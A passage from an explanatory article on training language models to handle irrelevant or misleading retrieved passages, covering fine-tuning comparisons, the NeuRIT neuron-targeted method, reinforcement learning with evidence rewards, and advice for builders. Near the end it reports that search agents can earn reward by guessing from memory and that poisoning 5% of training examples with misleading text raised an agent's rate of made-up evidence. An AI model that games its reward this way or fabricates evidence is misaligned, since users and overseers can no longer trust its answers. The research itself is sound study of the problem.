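IRM was the best method for Llama 2, but for Llama 3 it did worse than training on the top search result. The gap between methods narrowed in both families, though by less than in the published figures. On Natural Questions, the published advantage of the best method over the worst falls from 21.9% for Llama 2 to 7.9% for Llama 3, but the Llama 3 figure excludes its weakest method, training only on gold passages. With every method included, the advantage falls from 33% to 26%.

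Results for larger models are mixed. On Natural Questions, scores from four ways of choosing training passages differed by at most 1.1 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 2.3 points for Llama 3 70B. Ding and colleagues also conclude that larger models learn more from a randomly chosen search result than from a gold passage. This was true of most models with at least 7 billion parameters, but Llama 3 70B gave more exact answers after training on gold passages.

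Amiraz and colleagues' results support the general trend. Averaged over four question sets, the hard set beat the better of the two ordinary sets by 4.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

These results don't show that strong models need no training. Every method improved the average score of all four models in the table, and the comparison of larger models doesn't include their scores without training. Ding and colleagues tested the methods with ordinary Wikipedia search results, so the study doesn't show how they compare on deliberately misleading passages.

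Much of the gain may not carry over to questions from other datasets either. Training Llama 3 8B on top results for Natural Questions raised its score on that dataset from 30.0% to 44.4%, while training it on HotpotQA raised the same score only to 34.3%. On TriviaQA, though, the model trained on HotpotQA did slightly better than the one trained on TriviaQA itself.

On HotpotQA, training also widened the gap between Llama 3 8B's confidence in its right and wrong answers. Before training, its average confidence, measured by the probabilities of its answer tokens, was 97.5% when it was right and 91.3% when it was wrong. After training on randomly chosen search results, the figures were 96.5% and 83.6%. The wider gap would make it easier to set a confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer.

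### Training only part of the model

Fine-tuning usually changes parameters throughout a model, which may disturb abilities unrelated to retrieval. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, instead looked for the neurons involved in handling retrieved text. A neuron here is a single unit whose value, or activation, depends on the input. Their method, NeuRIT, compares a neuron's activation $v_0$ with the question alone and $v_1$ with a passage added, and scores its contribution to the answer $y$ as

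$$A = (v_1 - v_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(y)}{\partial v_\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad v_\alpha = v_0 + \alpha(v_1 - v_0)$$

The integral is the average effect that a small change in the neuron's activation has on the probability of the answer. If the passage raises the activation from 0.2 to 1.2 and that average effect is 0.03, the neuron's score is 0.03. The researchers used about 400 HotpotQA questions to select 100 neurons associated with relevant passages, 100 with irrelevant ones and 30 with both.

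Training then has two stages. In the first, only the neurons for irrelevant passages change, and the model learns to end its reply immediately when the passages are useless. In the second, the model learns to summarize the relevant evidence, using summaries written by GPT-4.1 mini. This stage changes all the selected neurons and the three layers where neurons associated with noise are most common.

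NeuRIT raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on seven question sets from 60.1% to 66.3%, although its training used only HotpotQA. The gain was 2.6 points for Qwen2.5 14B and 1.5 for Mistral 7B. The separate parts contributed as follows, averaged over five of the sets:

| Version for Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 62.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA training on the same summaries | 62.3% |
| First stage only | 61.2% |
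| Second stage only | 66.4% |
| Both stages, layers chosen using random neurons | 63.7% |
| Both stages, without neuron updates in the second | 68.2% |
| Full method | 68.5% |

The neurons were mainly useful for identifying which layers to train. These were the model's last three, so a builder could try training those layers without searching for neurons first.

The first stage was meant to teach the model to abstain, but when the passages lacked the answer, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 20.4% to 25.8%. The trained model seems to have answered from memory more often, as the models trained on hard distractors may also have done. Accuracy also rose from 79.2% to 86.7% when the passages contained the answer, which is better evidence that the model's reading improved.

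In the same study, the older published model from Yoran and colleagues averaged 56.1% on the seven sets, compared with 59.9% for the chat version of Llama 2 13B. The lower score may reflect a mismatch with the model's training, because Yoran's model had learned to give short answers from one passage at a time and this test supplied several.

### Reinforcement learning

The methods so far use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, compared the two by training models on questions that came with a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither. One form of reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, while the other also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful text during its reasoning.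 A judge model checked the extract.

These are average scores on the three retrieval datasets with distractors:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered all three averages. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages a model's existing abilities. The damage extended beyond retrieval. With a random document in the prompt, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-30B's score on competition mathematics from 60.1 to 38.4. Earlier successes with supervised fine-tuning mostly involved models that answer directly. Lee and colleagues used models that reason first, and training them to imitate written answers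 may have disrupted that reasoning.

When a model is rewarded for correct answers, it gets the same reward whether it read the answer or remembered it. Rewarding evidence addresses this, and it helped both Qwen models, but the DeepSeek model did better on these datasets with the simpler reward for correct answers.

The same weakness affects search agents. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that the search environment had the largest effect on how well these agents performed. It also warns that when the collection lacks key documents, an agent may earn its reward by guessing from memory, and training then reinforces the guessing. Misleading documents can have a similar effect. *SOAR* (2026) replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training examples, choosing questions that the model could answer from memory. Even this small share slightly raised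 the rate at which an agent called Search-R1 made up evidence, by 2.15%, compared with 0.33% for an agent whose training took account of where its information came from.

### Deciding whether to train

Training is worth considering when a model answers well from gold passages alone but often fails when distractors are added. If most errors occur because the search missed the answer, better search will help more. A builder should fix the prompt first, since training can appear to improve robustness when it only teaches the expected answer format. The best candidates for training are small open models that will serve one collection for a long time, because training has to be repeated for each new model.

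A reasonable first training set pairs about 1,000 real questions with the system's own search results, including failed searches about as often as they occur in practice. For a private collection, the model should be trained to abstain when the search fails. The builder can then train a second model with hard distractors added to the data, and keep the distractors only if they improve results on new questions. A third model, trained on the same questions and answers but without passages, shows how much of the gain comes from learning the answer style. All three models should be tested with the same passages.

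To check for lost skills, the builder should run the original and trained models on the same questions and count the answers that changed from right to wrong. The test should cover gold passages alone, passages with a changed answer, and questions the collection can't answer. It should also cover the model's other tasks in the system, such as writing summaries, following a format or doing calculations. If only those other tasks get worse, a LoRA adapter is a simple fix, because the system can switch it on for prompts with retrieved passages and use the original model for everything else.
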